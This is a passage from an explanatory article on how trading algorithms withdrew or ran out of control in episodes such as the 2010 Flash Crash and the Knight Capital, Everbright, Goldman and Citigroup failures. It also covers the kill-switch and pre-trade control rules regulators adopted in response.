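| Filtering displayed orders | Firm's capital, through better predictions | No | Spoofers | Either |
| Position limit | Firm's capital | On one side of the market | Its own holdings | Written |
| Data check, loss limit, price pause | Firm's capital | Yes | Rivals, bad data or its own faults | Written |
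| Self-trade prevention | Firm's fees and legal position | No, it loses single orders | The firm's other programs | Written |
| Exchange's mass cancellation | Firm's capital | Yes, until reset | Rivals hitting many quotes at once | Written by the exchange, with limits set by the firm |

None of these defences protects the running process or treats the owner as a threat. Some make the program easier to stop. A firm that can withdraw all its quotes within a fraction of a millisecond, before rivals trade against them, can use the same command when its staff want the program out of the market. Someone still has to notice the problem and send the command.

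## What happens when many trading algorithms defend themselves at once?

When one market maker's program withdraws its quotes, customers can usually trade with another firm. On 6 May 2010, so many programs withdrew within a few minutes that some shares had almost no serious buyers left. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, released their findings on 30 September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Much of the sequence below comes from passages of those findings that Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash* (2017).

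### From one sale to a market-wide crash

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with prices already volatile and liquidity thinning, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk on shares it already owned. The E-mini is a Chicago futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The company's algorithm was set to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

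A rule like this treats heavy trading as a sign that the market can absorb more. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast firms then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the algorithm sells 5,400, even though no new investors are buying.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers that afternoon. They prefer to hold very little, so they soon sold again, often to one another. The broker Themis Trading cites official figures showing that they traded 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the total. Yet the high-frequency accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues identified never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined. Themis Trading blames this rapid reselling, known as "hot potato" trading, rather than the order, for making the algorithm sell so quickly. Meanwhile,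 other traders bought futures and sold shares or share funds to offset them, which spread the selling to the stock market.

By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts and had 40,000 left to sell. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, in which each forced sale sets off the next. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and the exchange then matched the waiting orders in an auction. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

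The five-second pause covered only the futures. In the stock market, sell orders, including stop-loss orders from small investors, kept arriving after many buyers had left. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some sellers traded at stub quotes, placeholder bids as low as a cent that market makers posted when they had to show a price but didn't want to trade. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels. The exchanges later cancelled the trades made at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 levels.

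### Why people hesitated to restart

After price moves triggered the programs' preset limits, staff weighed possible bad data, risk limits and the day's profits. According to the findings, some also doubted that their systems could handle the volume, while others feared that a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about yet. They also worried that the exchanges would cancel some trades but not others.

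That last worry was reasonable. Suppose a share was worth $40 before the crash, and a firm buys one at $15 and resells it at $38, for a profit of $23. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the firm has sold a share it doesn't own. It must then buy one at $40, so it loses $2 overall. The cancellation helps whoever sold at $15, at the expense of the firm that stayed in the market to buy.

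Even a firm that doesn't fear cancellations can't be sure that a low price is a bargain. Say the price has fallen 5%. The firm thinks that either the fall is an accident and the price will regain the 5%, or there is real news and the price will lose another 10%. If *p* is the chance of an accident, buying breaks even when 5*p* = 10(1 − *p*), so the firm should buy only if it thinks *p* is above two-thirds, and otherwise it is prudent to pause.

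### One firm's pause sets off another's

In a hypothetical market, ten market-making programs share the buying equally. Investors are selling enough to push the price down by 30/*k* per cent when *k* programs are quoting. Each program pauses when the fall reaches its limit, and the limits run from 3.0% to 4.8% in steps of 0.2 percentage points.

| Programs quoting | Fall in price | Programs that now pause |
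|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0% | The one with a 3.0% limit |
| 9 | 3.3% | The one with a 3.2% limit |
| 8 | 3.75% | Those with limits of 3.4% and 3.6% |
| 6 | 5.0% | The remaining six |

Nobody is left to buy. If the selling had been slightly weaker and the price had fallen 2.9%, all ten firms would have stayed. They would also have stayed if the most cautious firm had set its limit at 3.1%. That firm's pause protects it from a loss but leaves the other nine with more shares to buy. The investors who still want to sell bear most of the cost. This is the same externality as in the small order book, except that here each withdrawal also makes the next one more likely.

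The outcome depends heavily on how similar the programs' limits are. If the limits ranged from 3% to 12% in steps of one percentage point, only the first program would pause, because a fall of 3.3% wouldn't reach the second program's 4% limit. According to Nautilus, the firms buying from Waddell & Reed on 6 May reacted in the same way because they were generally using similar algorithms.

Competition corrects this only in part. Firms have reason to pause, because pausing during a false alarm loses them a few minutes' profit, while buying through a real collapse may bankrupt them. A firm that buys near the bottom of a false alarm does very well, and after the futures pause firms did begin to see the low prices as an opportunity. But the first firm to return risks buying alone. A market-wide halt reduces that risk, because firms can submit bids together before anyone has to trade.

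### The traders who did not change their behaviour

Some fast traders stayed in the market on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out intermediaries, which bought and sold all day while holding little. An intermediary had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, have an average end-of-day position of at most 5% of its trading volume, and stay close to its end-of-day position from minute to minute. The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. Because the classification used only trades from 3 to 5 May, an account couldn't drop out of its group by behaving differently in the crash.

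For each group they then estimated, second by second,

Δ*y*ₜ = α + φΔ*y*ₜ₋₁ + δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢΔ*p*ₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ,

where *y* is the group's net holdings, *p* is the price, Δ means the change from one second to the next, εₜ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained, and the sum covers the current second and the previous 20. A positive β₀ means that the group tends to buy in the same second as the price rises. They let every coefficient take a different value while prices were falling on 6 May, and tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

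Only one of the high-frequency traders' price coefficients changed significantly, the one for the price change four seconds earlier. A joint test found little evidence that their trading pattern changed. The slower market makers' pattern did change, and the official findings indicate that fewer of them were active during parts of the crash.

The high-frequency traders' usual behaviour did not especially help a large seller. On normal days they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, which fits the theory that they trade against stale quotes. They accounted for 58% of the buying that used up the last offers before a price rise, compared with 34% of all buying from existing offers. On 6 May they bought some contracts early in the decline, then sold about 2,000 shortly before the five-second pause, as the price fell further.

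The study doesn't settle whether high-frequency traders and market makers caused the crash, because prices and holdings affect each other and the regression can't separate the two directions. It does show that these traders were far too small to absorb the sale. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, while longer-term investors were selling about 30,000 more than other longer-term investors were buying. A different group bought most of the difference, probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

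The data also leave out orders that never traded. A firm could have cancelled most of its standing bids and still shown much the same relation between its trades and prices. The finding "did not change when prices fell" therefore applies to trades, and we can infer little from it about how much those firms were offering to buy.

### Other explanations for 6 May

According to Compliance Week, the regulators' preliminary report in May 2010 found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism. Later researchers mostly accepted that the large sale mattered but disagreed about why it disrupted the market so badly.

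Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) emphasizes a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy in the market where a large investor is selling and quickly resell elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers in other markets (Menkveld, 2017). If they stop, the seller has only the local buyers. INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices on different trading venues diverged just before the crash, and that the first shares affected were also the first to crash. This timing fits the paper's explanation, but thinning liquidity could have caused both the divergence and the crash. Arbitrage also can't have stopped entirely if arbitrageurs took most of the excess selling in the E-mini.

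Madhavan's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* (2012) likewise found that splitting trading among many venues helped to explain the extreme price moves. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara measured unusually "toxic" order flow in the hours before the crash, meaning signs that market makers were losing to better-informed traders. The data firm Nanex disputed the official account of the sale, arguing that the fund company's algorithm never sent orders that would execute immediately. However, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the algorithm's orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. US authorities later alleged that Navinder Sarao's false orders had contributed to the imbalance that day.

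These accounts are compatible with firms withdrawing to protect themselves. Market makers facing toxic orders have a reason to leave, and so do arbitrageurs who no longer trust the prices on one side of their trade. It is still unclear who withdrew first and how much of the fall would have happened without the withdrawals.

### US Treasuries, 15 October 2014

A market can also lose most of its liquidity while its fastest traders stay. On the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury note fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes and then rose to 1.99% in the next five. Yields fall when bond prices rise, so prices jumped and then dropped. No news explained the move. For the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), staff from five agencies investigated using records that identified individual firms, and compared the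 day with 16 others.

The report distinguishes banks from principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer. As prices rose, the trading firms' share of trading in the ten-year note grew to about 74%, and the banks' share fell to 21%. The trading firms kept the gap between their buying and selling prices narrow but reduced the size of their offers. Banks widened their gap considerably, and for short periods had few or no offers to sell. Banks relied more on manual trading than the trading firms did, so pulling back from the market isn't unique to algorithms.

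Between 9:30 and 9:45, the amount on offer in the ten-year note was about a fifth of its average for the year. The small order book from the start shows how a large seller can get a worse price even when the spread stays narrow. If the market maker cuts its bid at $9.99 from 400 shares to 80, the spread is still two cents, but an investor who sells 500 shares now collects $4,971.20, which is $21.80 less than before. That is three-quarters of the $29 the investor would have lost if the market maker had withdrawn completely.

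Staying did have some value in the Treasury market. Trading volume reached six to ten times its usual level, prices moved without gaps, and the trading platforms didn't cancel or adjust any trades. The staff thought the trading firms' market making had probably helped prevent gaps. They also found other programs at the same kind of firm buying aggressively as prices rose. These programs were mostly adding to their positions, so the purchases were unlikely to be hedges for the firms' market making.

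The staff found no single cause. The episode counts against a simple version of the externality argument, in which a crisis begins when algorithms switch themselves off. Smaller offers were enough to make the market fragile, and most of the reduction came from the trading firms, none of which stopped trading.

### US shares and funds, 24 August 2015

Under rules adopted after 2010, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds whose prices moved too far. There were many such pauses on Monday 24 August 2015. SEC staff described that morning in a research note, whose opening appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. More than a fifth of the companies in the index fell at least 10% at some point in the first 15 minutes.

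Exchange-traded funds suffered most from the loss of liquidity. In the opening minutes, the number of their shares on offer near the current price was over 90% below normal, while trading volume rose to more than five times its usual level. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in funds and similar products.

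A market maker normally works out what such a fund is worth from the prices of the shares the fund holds. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016) that this requires a smoothly functioning market in those shares. On 24 August the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35, though traders could buy and sell the others elsewhere. A program that could not value a fund had good reason to offer little or nothing. Every trading halt in a share could also make the funds holding it harder to value.

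Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (2016), studied 1,569 funds, of which 302 had at least one pause. Funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds with the largest falls in liquidity were five times as likely. The pauses that morning therefore came partly from traders withdrawing their offers and partly from a rush to sell. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were also more likely to pause.

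Halting trading didn't always help. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, noted that 60% of the halts came when prices were rising from their lows, so they also held up buyers who were bringing prices back to normal. A market-wide halt would have given everyone 15 minutes to value their holdings, but it required the S&P 500 index to fall by 7%. The official index used New York Stock Exchange prices, including Friday's prices for companies that hadn't opened there yet. It showed a fall of only 5.2%, so the market-wide halt wasn't triggered.

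## Why did some trading algorithms run on when they should have been stopped?

A runaway algorithm keeps sending unwanted orders and nothing stops it in time, whereas much of the harm in the crashes of 2010 and 2015 came from programs that stopped trading. The best-documented runaway algorithm is Knight Capital's router, whose failure began nine years before anyone noticed it.

### Knight Capital, 2003 to 2012

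The router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 shares each. It kept a running count of the shares bought so that it would stop at 1,000.

In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code. The SEC found that nobody retested Power Peg afterwards, so nobody noticed that it could no longer register when an order was complete. The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing called the old code.

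In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, but reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. A server without the new code would therefore run Power Peg when it received a flagged order. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight didn't require anyone to.

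At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began to email staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived.

After the opening, flagged orders reached the eighth server, which bought or sold the shares that customers wanted and then kept trading. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router. The old code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

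As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account where Knight temporarily put trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible. Their main risk monitor gave no automatic warnings and didn't display the limits that applied. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures that morning were wrong.

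Knight left the router connected to the market while its technology team looked for the fault. Knight's attempted repair then spread the fault to the seven good servers. The SEC did not report how Knight finally stopped the router. It fined the firm $12 million, the first penalty under a 2010 rule on brokers' risk controls (SEC, 2013).

### Which check would have stopped the router?

A second technician could have found the missed server in the last days of July. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing count. On the morning of the failure, someone who read the first email would have had 89 minutes to find the fault before trading began.

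Those checks all depend on somebody catching this particular mistake. Knight could also have stopped the router without understanding what was wrong with it. For example, comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have shown the problem almost at once, since the router was buying far more shares than customers had ordered.

A working position limit would have stopped the orders nearly as quickly. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. After about 45 minutes, the firm held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. At that average rate, roughly $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. If the limit had taken a minute to cut off the router, Knight would have held about $150 million of unwanted positions and, if losses scaled with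 positions, lost about $10 million instead of $460 million.

Knight did have a price control that kept the router from buying far above the market price or selling far below it, but the control didn't apply to orders that Knight received before the opening and meant for the opening auction. The 212 orders were of this kind.

Knight's earlier loss from test data should have prompted a wider review. The SEC found that the firm only made changes to prevent the same problem from recurring and did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

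### Everbright Securities, 16 August 2013

Everbright, a state-controlled Chinese broker, had a much shorter failure. Its trading system mistakenly sent buy orders worth 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) (CNN, 2013). The firm said the trader's limit for the day was 80 million yuan, so the orders were almost 300 times the limit. About 7.27 billion yuan of them went through. In a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*, China's securities regulator blamed design defects, including a failure of the control on how much the system could buy.

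The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* puts the orders between 11:05 and 11:07. In those two minutes, the main Shanghai index rose to 5.96% above its previous close. Exchange staff traced the buying to Everbright at 11:06 and phoned the firm at 11:07. The people they reached were out of the office or didn't know enough to explain the orders.

Everbright's orders all complied with the exchange's rules on price and size, so the exchange's computers accepted them. A surprisingly large purchase is also harder for staff to recognise as an error than an absurd price, because it may be intentional. There was little left to cancel anyway, because each order expired at once if it didn't trade. In practice, only an automatic limit inside the firm could have stopped the orders in time.

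Everbright's actions after the error did more to protect its capital than its software had. Rumours spread that there was good news for banks or that the exchange's systems had failed. Everbright didn't announce the error until 14:19, more than three hours after the orders. That day it sold 1.85 billion yuan of shares through exchange-traded funds, about a quarter of what it had bought by mistake. It also sold short 7,130 futures contracts to offset losses on the shares it still held, according to FinanceAsia's *China Everbright Securities shares plunge after fine*.

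Other investors had followed the surge. Someone who bought the index at its peak of 2,198 had lost about 5% by the announcement, when it stood at 2,082. Unlike Everbright, the people buying from it didn't know why prices had jumped.

The regulator treated these sales as insider trading and counted 87.21 million yuan as unlawful income, according to Shine's *Everbright fined, income confiscated for insider trading in market glitch*. The final penalties came to 523 million yuan, about six times that amount, and four former executives were banned from the industry for life, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013). The head of the trading unit went to court, arguing that a trading error wasn't inside information and that the sales followed the unit's normal hedging strategy. He lost the case, which Asian Legal Business reported on.

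His argument has some merit, because firms routinely hedge unwanted positions and leaving billions of yuan unhedged would have been reckless. But Everbright could have announced the error before hedging. It would probably have got worse prices, but the investors who bought from it would have known about the error.

### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

Four days later, Goldman Sachs also had a failure in options trading. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, the bank's software tried to match its indications of interest with customers' orders. An indication of interest is a conditional offer that isn't supposed to trade by itself. After Goldman introduced a new matching function, a configuration error turned these offers into live orders, all priced at $1.

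The SEC (2015) found that Goldman's software sent about 16,000 such orders to the exchanges in less than an hour, before the options market opened. When it opened, about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes. If Goldman sold a 100-share contract at $1 a share when it was worth $4 a share, the bank lost $300.

Goldman had automatic blocks that shut off outgoing messages when the software sent them too quickly. During the incident, an employee lifted several of them. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policies on the blocks and that the staff responsible didn't fully understand them. Staff in that position can see a block as a technical nuisance holding up legitimate orders.

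Goldman's price check also missed most of the orders because the bank had set it very loosely before the opening. The narrower range used during normal hours would have stopped thousands of them.

Goldman lost $38 million and paid a $7 million penalty. It could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). Most of the difference would have gone to the traders on the other side. But the Shanghai Stock Exchange let Everbright's trades stand, reasoning that the law protected trades made under its rules and that cancelling them would have hurt investors who had sold at high prices. An owner's losses from a runaway algorithm therefore depend partly on what others decide after it stops.

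### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The Citigroup case began with a typing error. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value of the basket of shares and another for the number of index units. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million in the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the entry created orders to sell $444 billion of shares, spread across 349 different stocks.

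The trader checked the size of the basket, but a data feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the index price. It displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected to see.

At 8:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and these removed $248 billion of orders. The trader overrode the others, which were soft blocks, all at once without reading the full list. A final pop-up showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

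An order-splitting algorithm then began to sell on a schedule spread over the rest of the day, so other traders never saw the full amount. Other controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders that reached the algorithm, but most of those had already partly traded. In less than 14 minutes, the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes.

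The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't pass them on. Its staff were busy phoning other trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts about the order. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, which was 20 minutes too late, and got no reply.

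The trader found the mistake. At 9:07 a risk screen showed a position $800 million short and growing quickly, although the trader expected it to be more than $1 billion long. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. At the average pace of selling, those three and a half minutes added about $350 million to the total sold.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. In 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined it a further £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers failings over four years. The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls.

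A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup had introduced one at its New York desk in 2013, and the limit was $4 billion in 2022. The bank did not extend the block to London until 11 days after the trade.

### Did any of these programs act to stay on?

| | Knight, 2012 | Everbright, 2013 | Goldman, 2013 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What started it | Old code on a server that a technician missed | Design defects in the trading system | Configuration error in new software | Number typed in the wrong field |
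| What kept it running | No working limit on the router, and a source that staff couldn't find | Failure of the limit on purchases | Loose price check, and an employee who lifted automatic blocks | Overridden warnings, and alerts that nobody acted on |
| Who stopped it | Knight | Orders ended at about the time the exchange phoned | Not named in the SEC's announcement | The trader |
| How long it took | About 45 minutes | About 2 minutes | Under an hour of orders, then minutes of trading | Just under 14 minutes |
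| Who bore the loss | Knight, and bystanders who got worse prices | Everbright, and investors who bought during or after the surge | Goldman, and traders who lost profits through cancellations | Citigroup, and probably investors who sold during the dip |

None of the regulators described a program that acted to keep itself running. Knight's extra bad orders came from the attempted repair. The Citigroup trader needed several attempts to cancel the order, but the FCA found that the algorithm performed as the bank expected, and it traced the failure to missing limits and poor monitoring.

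In the Goldman and Citigroup cases, people overrode automatic safeguards, which is nearly the opposite of software resisting being stopped. At Goldman, automatic blocks stopped the messages, and an employee let them through. At Citigroup, the software offered the trader a button to cancel everything, but the trader chose the one that overrode the warnings.

This is good evidence about what makes trading programs hard to stop, but weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do, because these programs had no way to resist being stopped.

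### The ordinary reasons for delay

Staff often don't know which program is responsible. At Knight, the stray trades showed up in an account that mixed trades from several systems. At Citigroup, the staff assigned to watch the orders were looking outside the firm for the cause of the fall in prices. A firm that can't identify the source may have to stop all its trading, which is a much bigger decision. Knight's router handled about 1% of trading in US-listed shares, while the whole firm handled about 10%.

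Alerts don't help much if staff receive too many of them or can't tell which are urgent. Citigroup already had a warning about this from May 2018, when it had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase first, split it in two and resent the first part. They didn't see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. By then Citigroup had bought 2 million shares without selling any, and it lost $2.7 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority noted that the monitoring system didn't link related orders or rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them one after another.

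Firms also fail to practise for an emergency or to test how their systems work together. Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time but never followed a bad order through all of them.

More recent findings suggest that such weaknesses are still common. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes a review of ten firms that trade with their own money. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of the firms understood their obligations, but the review found shortcomings in testing and in how they put new software into use. Putting new software into use was also Knight's problem 13 years earlier. In November 2026 the FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) listed algorithmic trading controls among its key areas.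 Jakubowski's *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (2026) reports that control failures at banks had led to unnoticed gaps in monitoring and to unintended trading positions. These findings summarise problems at groups of firms, so they don't show how long any one program ran or who stopped it.

Some firms may also have delayed because disconnecting a healthy program loses business and annoys customers. The SEC didn't cite this as a reason for Knight's delay, and it would probably have been a poor one. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute the router ran. Suppose that disconnecting it for ten minutes would have cost $200,000 in lost business, and that leaving a real fault running for that long would have cost $100 million. Disconnecting would then have been the better choice if the chance of a real fault was above one in 500. If staff had needed to disconnect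 the whole firm, at a cost of, say, $5 million, the chance would have had to be above one in 20.

Evidence of this concern is clearer at the exchange. The Shanghai Stock Exchange gave three reasons for not closing the whole market on 16 August 2013. It doubted that it had the legal authority, the surge was short, and futures contracts were due for settlement that day, so a closure would have seriously disrupted the futures market.

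False alarms can also lead a firm to weaken a safeguard long before anything goes wrong. Citigroup's algorithm suspended trading in a share if the price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. This was understandable, because a 5% limit would have interrupted many legitimate orders. But nobody reviewed the change for more than two years, and on 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders. Four days later Citigroup restored the 5% threshold.

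## Why did regulators require kill switches, and how do they work?

Before 2011, US brokers could go much further than loosening a threshold. They could let customers trade with no automatic checks at all.

Only members can trade directly on an exchange, so a hedge fund normally trades through a broker that is a member. The broker is legally responsible for every order that carries its identifier. But some brokers let customers send orders to the exchange without passing through the broker's systems. The industry called this "naked" access if nothing checked the orders on the way. In *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), which sets out the rule that ended the practice, the SEC warned that such a broker might not know what its customers were trading and would have no way to control it. One estimate put naked access at 38% of US share trading, and a broker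 that wrote to the SEC gave a range of 10% to 38%.

Customers wanted naked access mainly because checks take time, and even a very quick check can make a firm lose the race for a stale quote. Trading under a broker's identifier could also save money, because exchanges gave volume discounts and a broker could pool many customers' orders to qualify.

The SEC gave a hypothetical example in which a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. By then it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Smaller errors had already happened. On 30 September 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm briefly pushed Google's share price down by as much as 93%. A year later, the broker Southwest Securities reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million because another broker that traded through it had gone far over its credit limits.

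### When is a safeguard worth its price?

Suppose a control costs a firm $1 million a year and prevents a failure that would otherwise have a 1% chance of happening each year. The failure would cost the firm $50 million and other people $200 million.

The firm's own expected loss is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000 a year. That is half the price of the control, so the firm doesn't buy it. The expected loss to everyone is $2.5 million a year, two and a half times the control's price. With these costs, the control is worth buying for society as a whole if the chance of failure is above 0.4%, but the firm would buy it only if the chance were above 2%. A legal requirement changes what the firm does when the chance is between those two figures.

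Firms arguably have strong reasons of their own to avoid ruin. The SEC agreed that brokers had a clear financial interest in protecting themselves from such errors, and it believed that most brokers with exchange access already had some pre-trade controls. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because they thought it too risky.

The reply holds up well for a firm with a valuable future. If a $50 million loss would close the firm and wipe out another $100 million of future profits, its owners stand to lose $150 million. Their expected loss is $1.5 million a year, so they buy the control. The reply is weak for a firm with $10 million of capital and no great prospects, because its owners can't lose more than that $10 million. The control is worth only $100,000 a year to them.

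Competition can weaken the reply even for the valuable firm. Suppose the control itself costs $1 million a year, and customers who bring in $2 million of profit a year would leave for a faster broker if the firm installed it. The total cost is then $3 million a year, and the firm does without the control. If the law requires every broker to have one, these customers have no faster broker to go to, and the cost falls to $1 million. The SEC made essentially this argument when it said that without a rule, the brokers that had declined to offer naked access could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to start.

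Competition can also remove a safeguard this way, without producing a program that resists its owner. The firm that compared two market-making programs for 20 days chose the riskier one because it hadn't yet seen a bad day, but a broker that offers naked access may fully understand the danger.

The SEC's cost estimates suggest that speed was a bigger obstacle than the price of software. The SEC expected the average broker to spend about $83,000 at the start and $82,000 a year after that. A broker building a system from scratch would need about $300,000 at the start. Brokers thought these figures were far too low, and some put the cost at $1 million or $2 million a year. But if the SEC was roughly right, the firm in the first example would have bought the software without being told to, since its own expected loss was $500,000 a year. Each check would still have slowed its trading, however.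 One commenter warned that the delay would make some small trading firms' algorithms useless. The SEC accepted that the rule could limit such firms' trading and reduce liquidity, but decided that the protection was worth it.

### The American rule blocks orders

Brokers had to comply with the new rule, 15c3-5, by 14 July 2011. It requires a broker to set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and to reject any order that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, or that seem to duplicate earlier ones. The SEC's example is someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. These checks must be automatic and take place before the order reaches the exchange.

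An order counts towards the customer's limit as soon as the broker sends it, whether or not it trades. Counting every order in full would affect market makers most, because they cancel nearly all of theirs. The SEC therefore lets brokers count only part of an order's value if a tested model shows that it is unlikely to trade. A broker may also divide a customer's limit between exchanges. For example, a customer with a $1 million limit who trades on five exchanges may have a separate limit of $200,000 on each. Each check then works without waiting for information from the other exchanges, but the customer can't place $300,000 of orders on one exchange even if it has few orders on the other four.

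Once a year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule doesn't mention a kill switch. A credit limit stops further orders once a customer reaches it, but it leaves existing orders in the order book. The rule also depends on brokers connecting their limits to something that can block an order, which Knight had not done more than a year after the deadline.

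### The European rule cancels them too

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, explicitly requires a kill switch. The regulation has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU.

Large firms often run several trading systems that they built or bought at different times, so linking them all to one button could be a big project. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows firms to use a mixture of switches and written procedures instead, provided that a single decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all their orders, or of whichever ones they choose. A procedure could therefore be a list of people to call, each with a switch for one system. This is cheaper than a single button, but it works only if everyone on the list answers.

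The kill switch is meant for emergencies, and RTS 6 requires several other safeguards that should act first. Firms must limit the price, value and size of each order and the number of messages they send. They must also have an execution throttle, which counts how many times a strategy has repeated itself. When the count reaches a set number, the throttle disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This happens even if no fault has been detected, because that many repetitions is reason enough to check the strategy.

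The trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who don't answer to that trader must both watch the trading as it happens. Their screens must show an alert within five seconds of a problem. At its average pace, Knight's router made about 7,500 trades and built up $12.5 million of unwanted positions every five seconds, so an alert that fast can prevent a disaster but still comes too late to prevent an expensive mistake.

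Firms sometimes have good reason to send an order that their own controls have blocked. The European Commission allows this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must check the order and a designated person must authorise it. Dismissing hundreds of warnings with one click, as a trader did at Citigroup, does not meet these requirements.

### Switches and halts at the exchange

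After Knight's failure, US exchanges decided not to rely entirely on their members. Flanagan (2012), in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*, reported that four exchange groups promised in September 2012 to watch for unusually high volumes from members and install kill switches. Two, Direct Edge and Bats, had both automatic and manual switches running by early December. Flanagan suggested that the exchanges may have moved quickly to avoid stricter laws.

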